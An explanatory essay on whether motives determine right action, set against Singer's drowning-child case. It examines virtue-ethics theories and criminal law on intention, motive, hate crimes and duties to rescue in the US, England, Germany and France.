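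So an act from a neutral motive, such as buying a newspaper to do the crossword, is permissible. Slote keeps the word "right" for acts from good motives. He considered a version on which the best motive is equal concern for everyone, but preferred one that balances care for the people close to us with care for everyone else. (In later work he built the theory around empathy.)

Under this theory, good motives include concern for results. A person who really cares about someone wants her help to work, so she will find out the facts before acting. The theory is also attractive because it doesn't let luck decide whether an act is right. If two people throw ropes to drowning children with equal care and one rope snaps, the theory implies that both acted rightly.

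Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, thinks Slote's view still implies that some right acts are wrong and some wrong acts are right. In a case he takes from Sidgwick, a prosecutor pursues a guilty man out of malice, but prosecuting may well be right because it prevents further crimes. In Hurka's reverse case, a prosecutor acts on good evidence and from a desire to protect the public, but the defendant is innocent. Hurka calls that prosecution objectively wrong despite the admirable motive. Slote could fairly resist this, because many people think someone who acts carefully on good evidence does nothing wrong even when the result is bad. The malicious prosecutor is a much harder case for Slote.

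### The man at the poolside

In 2003 the philosopher Ramon Das described a man who is dating a woman with a young child. The man saves the child from drowning in a swimming pool. He has no concern for the child and does it solely to impress the mother, so that she will sleep with him.

Slote's criterion makes the rescue wrong because the man in Das's example is indifferent to whether the child lives. Slote might say that wanting to sleep with someone is a neutral motive, but the man's indifference would still make the act wrong by this criterion. That verdict is very hard to accept, since another guest who knew exactly what was in the man's mind would have had no reason to hold him back.

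Rosalind Hursthouse, another leading virtue ethicist, avoids this result. She holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. A kind person would have dived in, so the man did the right thing, whatever he was hoping for. A non-donor also can't use this criterion to defend herself by pointing to her own good heart, because the test is whether a virtuous person would have given.

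Her criterion has a different weakness, which Doviak takes from Robert Johnson. There are some situations a virtuous person would never get into. Suppose a man pushes a child into the pond as a joke and then sees that the child can't swim. No virtuous person would be in his position, so a strict reading of the criterion implies that anything he does next is wrong, including pulling the child out.

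Slote's criterion also faces a problem if the man at the poolside can't act from a good motive. Most philosophers accept Ross's premise that we have a duty to do something only if we are able to do it, or that "ought" implies "can". Suppose the man can only dive in to impress the mother, or stay where he is because he doesn't care about the child. Slote's criterion makes both options wrong, so he can do nothing right and has no duty to save the child.

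Slote had already replied that a thoroughly malevolent man who sees someone he could hurt can still hold back, and that this wouldn't be wrong because it wouldn't express his malevolence. Doviak answers with the example of a wicked man who would hold back only because he fears prison, which Doviak calls a "pathetic form of self-concern". That answer is open to doubt, since fear of prison hardly seems a bad motive in itself. But Slote's reply fails in the case of the drowning child, as Fink points out in *Acting with Good Intentions*. The man's only motive for going into the pool is a bad one, so the child drowns if he refuses to act on it.

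Mixed motives cause another difficulty. Doviak imagines a philanthropist who pays for a hospital in a poor part of a city, partly because she loves the city and partly because she is obsessed with her reputation. Either motive would have been enough on its own. If the good motive makes her act right and the bad one makes it wrong, her act is both right and wrong.

### Adding up virtues and vices

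Doviak tries to solve all three problems by scoring every virtue and vice an act would express, then comparing the act's total with those of the person's other options. Virtues score between 0 and 1, and vices between 0 and −1. In his example, an act scores 0.2 for justice, 0.4 for benevolence, −0.3 for cowardice and −0.1 for infidelity, for a total of 0.2. An act is right if no alternative has a higher total, even if its own total is negative.

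The wicked man now has a duty he can carry out. Hurting his victim would be malevolent and unjust, for a total close to −2, while holding back would express only his self-concern. The philanthropist's hospital gets a single total, so it can't be both right and wrong. For the man at the poolside, the sums might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Option | Manipulation | Callousness | Concern for others | Total |
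|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the child and go on pursuing the mother | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Save the child to impress the mother | −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Saving the child wins by a full point, so it is his duty, although his motive is still deplorable.

Renz (2020), in *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)*, interprets the case in this way and then asks why the man should have only two options. Suppose he could also save the child out of self-righteousness. This motive is unattractive, but closer to virtue than wanting to manipulate a woman into bed. If the self-righteous rescue scores −0.3 for self-righteousness and 0.1 for concern, its total is −0.2, which is higher than the manipulative rescue's −0.5. The manipulative rescue, which was his duty when he had only two options, is now wrong, even though he does exactly the same thing and the child is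 just as safe.

Doviak could borrow a reply from Sidgwick. If the man wants to impress the mother, he probably can't set that motive aside while doing what it prompts, so a purely self-righteous rescue isn't open to him. But we can make it open to him by changing the story so that the mother is indoors. The man could then pull the child out and slip away before she comes back, feeling superior to everyone else at the pool, or he could stay and take the credit. Both options are open to him, and leaving scores better. Staying to take the credit may be shabby, but it's absurd to conclude that he was wrong to save the child.

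The scores raise a more basic problem. Das stipulated that the man doesn't care about the child. He feels the same whether or not he dives in, so it is unclear why he should get −0.9 for callousness if he stays dry and 0 if he dives in. If he gets −0.9 in both rows and loses the 0.1 for a concern he doesn't have, both options total −1.5, and leaving the child to drown is permissible. Doviak may answer that the man *expresses* his callousness only by leaving the child. That is plausible, but leaving is callous because the child will die, and this fact could have made it wrong without any scoring. Similarly, Doviak says the philanthropist's virtue outweighs her vanity because the benefit is so large, but the size of the benefit is a fact about the hospital rather than her motives.

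In another of Renz's counterexamples, a man called Larry loves stealing and is deciding whether to steal out of envy or boredom. Boredom is less vicious, so Doviak's theory implies that he ought to steal out of boredom. This counterexample is less convincing, because Larry could just not steal. Renz replies that an option is available only if it is psychologically live for the person, and Larry is set on stealing. By that test, a passer-by who never considers getting wet doesn't have the option of saving the child.

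### Realised motives and chosen intentions

Joseph Walsh proposed a different repair in 2016. He holds that an act is right if it *realises* a praiseworthy motive, that is, brings about what the motive aims at, and wrong if it realises a blameworthy one. As Renz explains, this separates the motives an act realises from those it merely expresses. Saving the child expresses the man's wish to manipulate the mother but doesn't realise it. Only sleeping with her would realise it, so that would be the wrong act.

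This keeps the rescue from being wrong but doesn't make it right. To make it right, Walsh gives the man a second, subordinate motive of sparing the mother pain. Renz objects that the man might have no decent motive at all and just see that saving her child is the best way to get what he wants. The rescue would then realise no praiseworthy motive, so it wouldn't be right. Walsh's criterion also excludes rescuers who fail through bad luck. Someone who swims to the child out of love but arrives too late hasn't realised her motive, so she hasn't acted rightly either.

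Fink bases rightness on intentions instead of motives, because we can choose what we try to do. On his account, we first ask which virtue the situation calls for. The right thing is then to act with the same intention as people who have that virtue. The drowning child calls for benevolence, and benevolent people try to save a child for the child's own sake. A person who feels nothing for the child can try to do that too. Fink compares him to a nurse who doesn't care about her patients and works for the wage, but still tries to meet their needs.

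This helps the unfeeling rescuer, but not the man at the poolside, who saves the child as a means to seduction. Fink accepts that this man acts wrongly and should have saved the child as an end. The man has no motive for doing that, so Fink has to say that people are free to act without any motive, a view he associates with Jean-Paul Sartre. In its favour, Fink notes that we would blame a good swimmer who let a child drown merely because he had no motive to help, which suggests that we think the swimmer could have helped anyway.

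That is a lot to assume for a verdict that is still hard to believe. Fink's treatment of the nurse is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his account. He grants Sverdlik's claim that a person's motive and ultimate intention have the same content. If the nurse is working for the wage, she ultimately intends the wage, and by Fink's own test she isn't acting benevolently. The same would be true of Mill's paid rescuer. Das objects more generally that virtue theories become plausible only as they stop being distinctively about virtue. Fink replies, correctly, that intentions are also inner features of the agent, but judging acts by intentions instead of motives still doesn't make the rescue right.

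### What the rescuer should be thinking about

Cox (2006), in *Agent-based theories of right action*, objects to this whole family of theories. He argues that it must be both possible and permissible to decide on a right act by thinking about what makes it right. Suppose someone finds an injured stranger on a lonely road. If helping is right because of the virtue it expresses, she has to think about her own virtue to think accurately about why she should help. But caring for someone means attending to their needs. If she stands over the stranger considering how benevolent she would be, she shows a vice Cox calls "moral narcissism".

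Slote needn't recommend thinking like this. He can say that good people just respond to the stranger. Cox replies that a theory has a problem if people who believe it must ignore it when deciding what to do. But some consequentialists accept this about their own theory, because calculating can have bad results, so Cox's principle is open to dispute. The objection is also weaker against Hursthouse, whom Cox also targets, since anyone who asks what a kind person would do will soon be thinking about the stranger. It works well against Doviak, because it would be grotesque for the man at the poolside to compare his scores while the child is under water.

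In *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics*, Van Zyl (2011) plausibly argues that Slote hasn't given an account of right action at all, if "right" means permissible or obligatory. His treatment of luck assumes a conceptual link between being wrong and being blameworthy. His criterion is much more believable as an account of blame. The man at the poolside deserves no credit and some contempt, and the rescuer whose rope snapped deserves no blame.

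Kind people act rightly so often that good motives and right acts must be connected somehow. Hurka thinks they are connected because both depend on what is good, not because one depends on the other. The child's survival is good, which makes it right to save the child and virtuous to want to. On this account, a person who cared about every good in proportion to its value and knew all the relevant facts would always act rightly, at least if acting rightly means doing the most good.

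Most of us fall short, but Hurka's account allows for that too. He imagines someone who cares 30 per cent more about her own good than about other people's. She will choose nine units of good for herself over ten for a stranger, which is wrong by that standard, but she will give up seven so that the stranger gets ten. Someone that mildly selfish would never let a child drown to save her shoes.

### Fear, inattention and indifference

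A man who nearly drowned as a boy sees a child drowning in a pond. He knows that the water is only waist-deep and he could make himself go in, but he is terrified and stays on the bank in tears until it is too late. He feels neither malice nor indifference. Slote might say, sometimes rightly, that a person who cared enough would have overcome the fear. But people who care a great deal can still give in to fear, and if this man is one of them, Slote's criterion permits him to let the child drown. Doviak does better, because he counts cowardice as a vice and going in would have taken courage.

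Inattention is harder for both of them. Two women walk by separately, and each sees arms waving in the water and thinks a child is playing. One is working out what to say to a friend whose mother has died, and the other how to get a colleague sacked out of spite. Slote's criterion makes it right for the first woman to walk on and wrong for the second. That can't be correct, since they saw the same thing and made the same mistake. Perhaps neither did wrong if the waving did look like play, but if one should have looked again, so should the other.

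If wrongness depended on motives alone, the man who walks past the drowning child because he doesn't care would be acting wrongly. But the wrong would lie in his indifference, which he would still have if he rescued the child to impress someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, it would be reckless to credit someone with a virtue because of a single act, especially without knowing her reasons. On the motives-alone view, then, a witness who saw a man leave a child to drown couldn't say that he had acted wrongly until she found out why he did it.

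Total dependence, the view that motives alone decide whether an act is wrong, helps the non-donor less than it seems to. She may keep her money because she is anxious about her old age, or because she never thinks about distant poverty. If fear and inattention clear her of wrongdoing, they also clear the frightened man and the distracted woman at the pond, so failing to donate and failing to rescue the child are as alike as Singer said. Her defence would also imply that the frightened man may stay on the bank, and that a bystander who shouts that he ought to go in is mistaken.

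## How does the criminal law use intention and motive, and how does it treat a failure to rescue?

People who think that moral judgment must take account of an agent's state of mind often point to the criminal law. A man who kills after months of planning commits murder. If he causes the same death through carelessness, he commits a much lesser crime, and if he causes it by an accident that nobody could have foreseen, he commits no crime at all. The victim dies in all three cases, so the difference must lie in the man's state of mind. They argue that if a court has to know his state of mind before it can judge him, so do the rest of us, and that Singer was therefore wrong to compare the drowning child with charitable giving without asking what each person had in mind.

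Courts do grade harms in this way. But this helps the non-donor only if the states of mind that matter in law are the kindness and lack of callousness she appeals to, and only if they matter for people who fail to help as well as for people who kill.

### Four states of mind and one death

Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires its *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Older statutes described it with words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly". According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, part of an online law textbook, these words had no fixed meaning, and the Model Penal Code urged legislatures to replace them with four defined terms. The Code is a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics, adopted in 1962. It has no legal force of its own, but the foreword to the Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) lists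 thirty-four states whose new criminal codes the Code had influenced to some degree. Its provisions on mental states have been its most influential part, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a Rutgers law review article.

The extracts in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* include the four definitions. Applied to a death, they come to this:

- A person causes it *purposely* if causing it is his "conscious object".
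- He causes it *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- He causes it *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- He causes it *negligently* if he is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it, and his failure to notice grossly departs from the care a reasonable person would take.

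Suppose a farmer opens a sluice gate, and the water drowns a child playing in the ditch below. In New Hampshire, whose homicide statute follows the four levels closely, his crime depends on what he had in mind. The New Hampshire General Court, the state's legislature, sets out the offences in *Chapter 630 Homicide* and the seven-year maximum sentence for the least serious in *Sentences and Limitations*.

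| Why the farmer opened the gate | Mental state | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had planned to drown the child | Purpose | First-degree murder | Life without parole |
| He wanted to water his field, and saw that the child could not get out | Knowledge | Second-degree murder | Life, or any term the court chooses |
| He wanted to water his field, knew that children often played there, and didn't look | Recklessness | Manslaughter | Up to 30 years |
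| He wanted to water his field, and it never occurred to him that a child might be there, though it should have | Negligence | Negligent homicide | Up to 7 years |

The third farmer's crime becomes second-degree murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". This rule is the closest ordinary homicide law comes to the idea of callousness. It raises the grade of the crime when a person has already caused a death by taking a risk he knew about.

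Legal systems differ on whether to distinguish killing on purpose from killing knowingly. New Hampshire treats the second farmer, who doesn't want the child to die, less severely than the first. The Model Penal Code, as Open Casebook reproduces it, classes both purposeful and knowing killings as murder. English law has no separate grade for knowledge, but since a House of Lords decision in 1998 a jury may find that a man intended a death if he knew it was virtually certain.

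English murder is also broader in that it does not require an intention to kill. *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, which independently advises on law reform in England and Wales, says that a person commits murder if he unlawfully kills someone while intending either to kill or to cause really serious harm. Someone who stabs a man in the hand, meaning only to injure him badly, is a murderer if the man dies, and must receive a life sentence. The Commission proposes to call this second-degree murder, with a maximum sentence of life, and to keep the mandatory life sentence for people who intended to kill. Its consultation closed on 30 September 2026 (Law Commission, *Law of homicide*, 2026). Rozenberg (2026), in *Murder, she wrote*, expects final recommendations in 2028, so the present law will apply for some time.

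### What the grades measure

The Commission wants to separate the two kinds of murder because it thinks that a person who intends to kill is usually more *culpable*, by which it means more blameworthy for their conduct. Whether the act was wrong is a separate question, as the farmers show. None of them should have opened the gate while the child was in the ditch, and a neighbour who saw what was about to happen would have shouted the same thing at all of them. The four offences reflect how much each farmer is to blame for opening it.

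She would also have shouted at a fifth farmer, who had checked the ditch a minute earlier and had no reason to think a child could get in. He commits no crime. Some philosophers would say that he did nothing wrong, and others that he did wrong but had a complete excuse. A jury will acquit him either way, so the fact that homicide requires a guilty mind doesn't settle whether an act can be wrong without one. For minor offences, which the Model Penal Code calls violations, the prosecution usually needn't prove any mental state.

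Attempts fit this account less neatly. The Law Commission explains that a person attempts murder if he intends to kill and does an act that is more than merely preparatory to killing. Thomson's Alfred, who gives his wife a cure that he thinks is poison, fits this description, and the fact that his plan couldn't have worked is no defence in English law. He could go to prison for an act that Thomson thought was permissible.

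Her view can be compatible with this. A policeman who knew what was in the bottle should let Alfred give his wife the medicine, and then arrest him. Alfred deserves punishment for trying to kill her, and if he stays at home he may try again with real poison. A critic could answer that the law forbids the attempt itself, so Alfred's intention does make his act wrong. The law of attempts doesn't settle which of them is right. But even if the critic is right, he has shown only that what a person is *trying to do* matters, and neither the man who walks past the pond to save his shoes nor the non-donor is trying to cause a death.

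### Mercy and greed

None of the Code's four mental states is a motive. If one farmer drowns the child to inherit some land, and another does it because the child has a painful and incurable illness, each has the child's death as his conscious object. Both commit first-degree murder if they planned it. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, but they often present evidence of one because a jury will more readily believe that a man killed on purpose if it knows he stood to inherit.

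The second farmer's case is a mercy killing. The Law Commission considered making mercy killing a separate and lesser crime, but provisionally decided against it because the killer still intends to kill. It accepts that genuine compassion can reduce a person's culpability, and that much of the public favours leniency. At present, prosecutors can show leniency by not charging, and judges can take the compassion into account in the sentence. Sometimes a partial defence reduces the crime to manslaughter. This is usually diminished responsibility, which requires a recognised medical condition, and some critics told the Commission that lawyers are stretching it to cover people who were just desperate to end someone's suffering. The Commission will consider a special defence for them in its next consultation.

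So an English court may treat a compassionate killer much more leniently than a greedy one, but compassion alone doesn't make the killing lawful. Similarly, on the acts-not-motives view, a good motive may count in a person's favour but doesn't by itself make the act right. People who think some mercy killings are morally right usually cite the patient's suffering and her wish to die, and those reasons would be just as good if the doctor felt no compassion.

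Greed can lead to a harsher sentence. New Hampshire abolished the death penalty for new cases in 2019, but its statute still contains the old procedure for imposing it, which lists killing "for pecuniary gain" as an aggravating factor. In a few cases, a motive also helps define the crime. In New Hampshire, knowingly killing the president is first-degree murder, instead of second-degree, if the victim's office motivated the killer.

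### Base motives and hate crimes

German homicide law gives motive a much larger role. *Homicide in German Law* (Andoor, 2020) translates the two main offences as murder (*Mord*, section 211 of the Criminal Code) and manslaughter (*Totschlag*, section 212). Both require an intention to kill, which in German law includes knowingly accepting that someone may die. The usual sentence for manslaughter is at least five years. An intentional killing is murder, which carries a life sentence, if it has at least one of the features listed in section 211. Some of these concern the method, such as cruelty. Others are motives, including greed, pleasure in killing and other "base motives", which German courts understand as motives that are especially contemptible and rank lowest by common moral standards.

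Section 211 defines the murderer more than the act of murder. Its second paragraph begins "A murderer is anyone who". The wording dates from 1941, when Nazi jurists wanted criminal law to identify types of offender. Many German lawyers dislike it for that reason, and an expert group recommended in 2015 that parliament change it. The critics worry that a court applying this section is condemning a kind of person.

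American lawyers have had a similar argument about hate crimes. In 1989, in Kenosha, Wisconsin, some young black men and boys were discussing a scene from the film *Mississippi Burning* in which a white man beats a black boy who is praying. One of them, Todd Mitchell, asked the others whether they felt like going after some white people, then pointed out a white boy. The group beat the boy so badly that he spent four days in a coma. The maximum sentence for Mitchell's offence, aggravated battery, was two years, but a state law raised the maximum to seven because he had chosen the boy for his race. The judge sentenced Mitchell to four years.

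In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mitchell's argument that Wisconsin was punishing him for his thoughts. It held that a state may not add to a sentence merely because a defendant has repugnant beliefs, but that judges had always considered why a defendant committed his crime. It added that legislators could reasonably think bias crimes do more harm, because they are more likely to provoke revenge and spread fear. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Extended Term of Imprisonment*, the maximum sentence for manslaughter can rise from 30 years to 40 if a jury finds beyond reasonable doubt that hostility to the victim's race or religion substantially motivated the crime.

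The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd objected in 2001 that hatred and prejudice are lasting dispositions, which nobody can shed at the moment of acting. She argued that longer sentences for hate crimes therefore punish offenders for their character, when the state should punish only what they chose to do. Ross had similarly argued that we can't have a duty to act from a good motive, because we can't choose our motives at will.

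But a bigot who never attacks anyone isn't punished for his prejudice, and neither is one who hits a black motorist purely because of a dented car. Prejudice counts only when it motivates a crime, and Mitchell could have avoided his whole four-year sentence by leaving the boy alone. This answers the charge that the law punishes character by itself, but it doesn't explain why the racist attacker should serve longer than one who wanted the boy's shoes. The Supreme Court's point about fear explains this in most cases, though not when the motive comes out only at the trial, from a diary, and nobody in the neighbourhood had been afraid. Someone who still wants a longer sentence in that case thinks the motive makes the attacker more blameworthy or the attack a worse wrong, and hate-crime law is compatible with either view.

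Anti-discrimination law, which the Court mentioned as a parallel, better supports partial dependence. A private employer in America can generally reject an applicant because she dislikes his tie, but not because he is black. She may send the same letter in both cases, but her reason makes the second rejection unlawful. The case resembles Sverdlik's racist handshake, with more at stake, and is probably the best legal example of a motive turning a permissible act into a forbidden one. But the employer had no duty to hire this applicant, so the example doesn't show that the lack of a bad reason could cancel a duty to help.

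### Two people on the bank

A mother and a stranger are by the pond when the mother's small son falls in. Each could easily reach him and knows that he will drown if nobody does, but neither cares. If they both stay where they are, the mother is guilty of a serious homicide offence in England and throughout the United States, quite possibly murder, while the stranger has committed no crime in England or in nearly all of the United States.

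Under the Model Penal Code, a person is criminally liable for an omission only if the law defining the offence expressly covers omissions or some other law gave him a duty to act. Parents have such a duty towards their young children. In 1918 an English court upheld the murder convictions of a father and the woman he lived with, who had starved his seven-year-old daughter. A lifeguard has a duty to swimmers because he has taken the job, and a person can acquire a duty to a helpless relative by taking him into his home. A person who creates a danger can also acquire a duty, so a man who pushes a child into the pond as a joke has to pull the child out, though a bystander doesn't.

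These rules are a problem for anyone who cites the law to show that everything depends on state of mind. The mother and the stranger know and feel the same, do the same thing, and the same child dies. Yet the mother may be guilty of murder and the stranger is guilty of nothing, because only she had a legal duty to the child. A court must establish that a person had a duty before her mental state can make her guilty of failing in it.

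In July 2017 Jamel Dunn, a disabled man in his early thirties, drowned in a pond in Cocoa, Florida, while five teenagers filmed him from the bank. In the recording they laugh at him and tell him nobody is going to help. None of them called the emergency services, and several days passed before the police recovered his body. The police at first said the teenagers had broken no law. They later recommended charging them with failing to report a death, a minor offence, but in 2018 the state attorney decided not to prosecute.

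The recording is about as clear as evidence of callousness gets, but it made no difference to whether the teenagers had committed a crime. If the reply from character were right about the law, the recording would have been enough to convict them. Most people who saw it thought that the teenagers had done something terrible and that Florida law had a gap. A few would say there was no gap, because nobody may force one person to serve another, however contemptible the refusal. That is a serious position, but it doesn't favor the warm-hearted non-donor over the teenagers, since it leaves all of them free to do nothing.

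### What rescue laws require

Many countries do require strangers to help. Heinrich (2025) explains in *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB*, a lecture sheet for law students, that section 323c of the German Criminal Code applies to everyone. The section covers accidents, meaning sudden events that seriously endanger people or valuable property, and wider dangers such as fires and natural disasters. A person must give the most effective help he can, within what is reasonable to expect of him. He needn't put himself in considerable danger or neglect another important duty. If he refuses, he is guilty of failing to help, whether or not the help would have worked. But refusing doesn't give him the special duty that a parent has, so it can't by itself make him guilty of homicide if the victim dies.

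Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, by acting himself or calling for assistance, when he could do so without risk to himself or others. Vermont has had a rescue law since 1967. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Emergency medical care*, a person who knows that someone else is exposed to grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance if he can do so without danger or interference with important duties to others.

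| | Mental state required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 323c | Intention, which includes recognising that someone may need help and accepting that they won't get it | One year in prison, or a fine |
| France, article 223-6 | Deliberate failure by someone who is aware of the peril | Five years and €75,000; seven years and €100,000 if the person in peril is under fifteen |
| Vermont, title 12, section 519 | Knowledge of the danger, and a wilful failure to help | A fine of $100 |

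MTR Legal's *Failure to Provide Assistance*, a German law firm's guide, describes the German offence as an intentional refusal to help. Vermont has not adopted the Model Penal Code's general definition of "wilfully", but under that definition a person normally acts wilfully if he acts knowingly. None of the three laws punishes a man who fails to notice the child, even if he should have noticed. If he hears a scream, suspects that someone is drowning and decides to finish his song first, he could be guilty in Germany. Mental states therefore matter here too, but the relevant one is his understanding of the situation.

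A person's motive doesn't affect whether he has broken these laws. The father who leaves the child because he has promised to be at his daughter's school concert would be guilty under all three, unless a court accepted that attending was an important enough duty. The man at the poolside, who saves a child only to seduce the mother, complies with all three. So does Mill's rescuer who hopes to be paid, although he loses a legal protection in Vermont. FindLaw's *Vermont Statutes Title 12. Court Procedure, § 519. Emergency medical care* (2024) includes a clause that protects rescuers from being sued for ordinary carelessness, unless they expect payment.

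The penalties vary far more than the mental states the offences require. A man who knowingly lets a ten-year-old drown risks seven years in prison in France and a $100 fine in Vermont. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.289* (2009) would have raised the fine to $1,000, but it is still $100. The Vermont General Assembly's *Interference with access to emergency services* punishes wilfully preventing someone from getting emergency help during or after a crime more heavily, with up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. Both Vermont offences require wilfulness, so the difference in punishment must have another basis, presumably the idea that it is worse to stop a rescue than to fail to attempt one.

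The rescue laws of Germany and France also have a troubling history. The German duty took its general form in 1935, when the Nazi government made it a crime not to help if "healthy popular feeling" required it. *Strafgesetzbuch* (1954), an East German edition of the criminal code, prints the section with those words struck out as Nazi. The Vichy government introduced the first French version in 1941, during the German occupation. Opponents of such laws can fairly point out that a state with the power to punish people for not helping may make bad choices about whom they must help. But a drowning child needs help under any government, and both countries kept the duty after the war while dropping its original purposes.

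### Charging the passer-by and the non-donor

Suppose a legislature made it a crime to cause a death by failing to give easy help, and graded the crime by the four levels. If the child plainly can't swim and nobody else is near, the man with the shoes knows the child will die, so his level is knowledge. If he thinks the child might reach the bank, his level is recklessness. He doesn't purposely let the child die in either case, since he would be just as pleased if someone else pulled the child out.

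The non-donor's level depends on how much she has read and how much money she keeps. Suppose she trusts an estimate that a charity prevents one death, on average, for every £4,000 it spends on mosquito nets, and she buys a £200 coat instead of giving. There is about a 1 in 20 chance that her £200 would have prevented a death. She isn't practically certain that anyone will die because of the coat, so at most she is reckless. A £4,000 gift would protect many people who each face a small risk, and if those risks are independent, the chance that it prevents at least one death is only about 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*). She would have to give about £18,400 to be 99 per cent sure, so a rich woman who believes the estimate and keeps that much does act knowingly.

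For a smaller gift, then, the four levels do separate the two people. But they would also separate two passers-by at the pond if the child's risk of drowning differed. If a child in difficulty had only a 1 in 20 chance of drowning without help, a passer-by who stayed dry to protect a £200 coat would be no more than reckless, though he should obviously still go in. Lower certainty may reduce the blame, and it reduces the expected good each could do, but it isn't a difference in kindness. A non-donor who has never heard that such charities exist is negligent at worst, like the woman who glances at waving arms and thinks a child is playing.

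The Code's definition of recklessness also requires that taking the risk be a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do in her situation. Law-abiding people often buy coats, so a court would probably not find her reckless. This doesn't answer Singer, because he argued that the ordinary standard is too low.

If we define the offence as Vermont does, there is almost no difference between ignoring a drowning child and not donating. The defendant has to know that another person is exposed to grave physical harm, and the informed non-donor knows this about a great many people. She couldn't name any of them, but that wouldn't matter in the law of killing. A man who kills a stranger by poisoning a jar on a supermarket shelf is as guilty of murder as if he had chosen his victim.

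Causation is a more serious difference in court, since a prosecutor could not hope to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular child died because one woman bought a coat. In *R v Broughton* (2020), a case the Law Commission cites, a man gave his girlfriend a drug at a music festival and failed to get help as she became dangerously ill. A medical expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90 per cent. The Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction because that figure left a reasonable doubt about whether she would have lived if he had got help. Heger and Jahn (2017), in *Effektive Bekämpfung von Gaffern*, report a similar difficulty in Germany, where prosecutors could in theory bring homicide charges against onlookers who get in the way of ambulance crews, but would soon have trouble proving causation or intention.

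Doubt about causation is a good reason not to convict her of homicide, but it doesn't show that she did nothing wrong. Hardly anyone believes that a person may ignore a 90 per cent chance of saving his girlfriend. Similarly, if an official steals a million pounds' worth of mosquito nets from a warehouse, investigators may never be able to link the theft to any one death, yet he can be almost sure that children died because of it. German law doesn't require causation for the lesser crime of failing to help, so such doubt can't explain why that crime doesn't cover people who ignore a charity's appeal.

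The remaining difference is that the German duty, as Heinrich describes it, is to help in acute emergencies, and poverty that lasts for decades is not a sudden event. In 1973, a year after Singer's paper, the American lawyer Richard Epstein used almost the same comparison to argue against a legal duty of easy rescue. If a court can make you save a stranger whenever the burden on you is small, he asked, must you also give $10 to a charity that needs it to save a starving child in a country at war? He thought judges would have no principled way to limit the duty.

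Germany and France have limited the legal duty to rescue to emergencies for decades, so the practical fear that it would spread further was exaggerated. There are also sensible reasons for the limit. A person meets few drowning children in a lifetime and can tell at once what to do, whereas a duty to relieve distant poverty would keep requiring more. A government that wants its citizens to pay for relief can tax them, which is fairer than prosecuting whichever of them the police happen to notice. These reasons concern how best to share and enforce a burden, and they may also affect how much a person must give over her lifetime. But they hardly explain why she needn't give anything, particularly if her government isn't raising the money.

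New Hampshire's highest court distinguished legal from moral duty in *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing Company* in the 1890s. It imagined a man who sees a two-year-old on a railway track with a car approaching, and who could safely lift the child off. If he doesn't, the court said, people might justly call him "a ruthless savage and a moral monster", but he is not legally liable for the death. The judges plainly didn't think his conduct was acceptable just because he had no legal duty to act. The French statute doesn't show that everyone has a moral duty to rescue either, because legislators can be wrong, and people who deny such a duty think the French legislators were wrong.

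In *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung*, a teaching sheet on section 323c of the German Criminal Code, Rath separates three questions: what could justify a duty of solidarity between human beings, what could make it a legal duty, and what could make breaching it a crime. Singer's conclusion concerns only the first. The Law Commission (2026) asked the public about the third in the plain-language version of its consultation, which asked whether there should be "a new crime for not helping or rescuing someone who is dying". A person might answer no because she distrusts the police or doubts that juries could judge a frightened bystander fairly, and still think it wrong to leave the child in the pond.

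## What does letting the child drown show about a person?

Terrance Tomkow agrees that the man who lets the child drown is a bad man, but denies that he does anything wrong. His argument goes like this:

1. A man who could easily save a drowning child and doesn't bother is a bad man.
2. If he had stayed at home that morning and never met the child, he would have been just as bad, because he would have been just as willing to let a child drown.
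3. So what is bad about him is his character, which he already had before he reached the pond.
4. So our horror at him doesn't show that he did anything wrong, and there is no duty to aid.
5. If there is no duty to save a child in front of us, there is none to save children far away, and it isn't wrong not to give.

Tomkow can accept that the man who lets the child drown and the woman who buys a coat instead of donating are alike in what they do. He can then hold that neither acts wrongly, whether or not she is kind. He can also explain why the man horrifies people and the woman doesn't, since walking past a drowning child reveals far more about someone's character than buying a coat does. If that fully explains the horror, Singer was wrong to treat it as evidence of a duty.

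### Heroes and Samaritans

In *What If the Stranger Is a Drowning Child?* (2012), the economist Bryan Caplan raises a similar doubt. Most people would praise someone who rescued the child, and some would call her a hero. Caplan asks why they would do that if she had only done her duty, and suspects that the rescue goes at least slightly beyond it. He also makes the separate point that even if she has a duty to rescue the child, it may be wrong to force her to do it at gunpoint.

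We praise people for doing their duty, especially when others might not have done it. A taxi driver who finds £20,000 on the back seat and hands it in may appear in the local paper, though keeping it would have been theft. We praise him because he has shown he is honest. Similarly, we can praise the rescuer for her courage or quick thinking without implying that she was free to walk on.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *What We Can Learn from Drowning Children*, replied that Caplan was looking at the wrong people, and that to find out whether an act is a duty, we should look at how we react to those who fail to do it. Hardly anyone resents a person for not volunteering for the Peace Corps, but we would be appalled by someone who walked past the child without a very good excuse.

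In his rejoinder, *Zwolinski, the Drowning Child, and the Good Samaritan*, Caplan rightly said that we often condemn people for failing to do things that are only "morally recommended". A woman who owns forty umbrellas and won't lend one to a neighbour in a downpour is mean, though most people would say she is within her rights. Zwolinski's test is better than Caplan's, but it doesn't answer Tomkow, who can say that we are appalled by the man who lets the child drown rather than by his failure to act.

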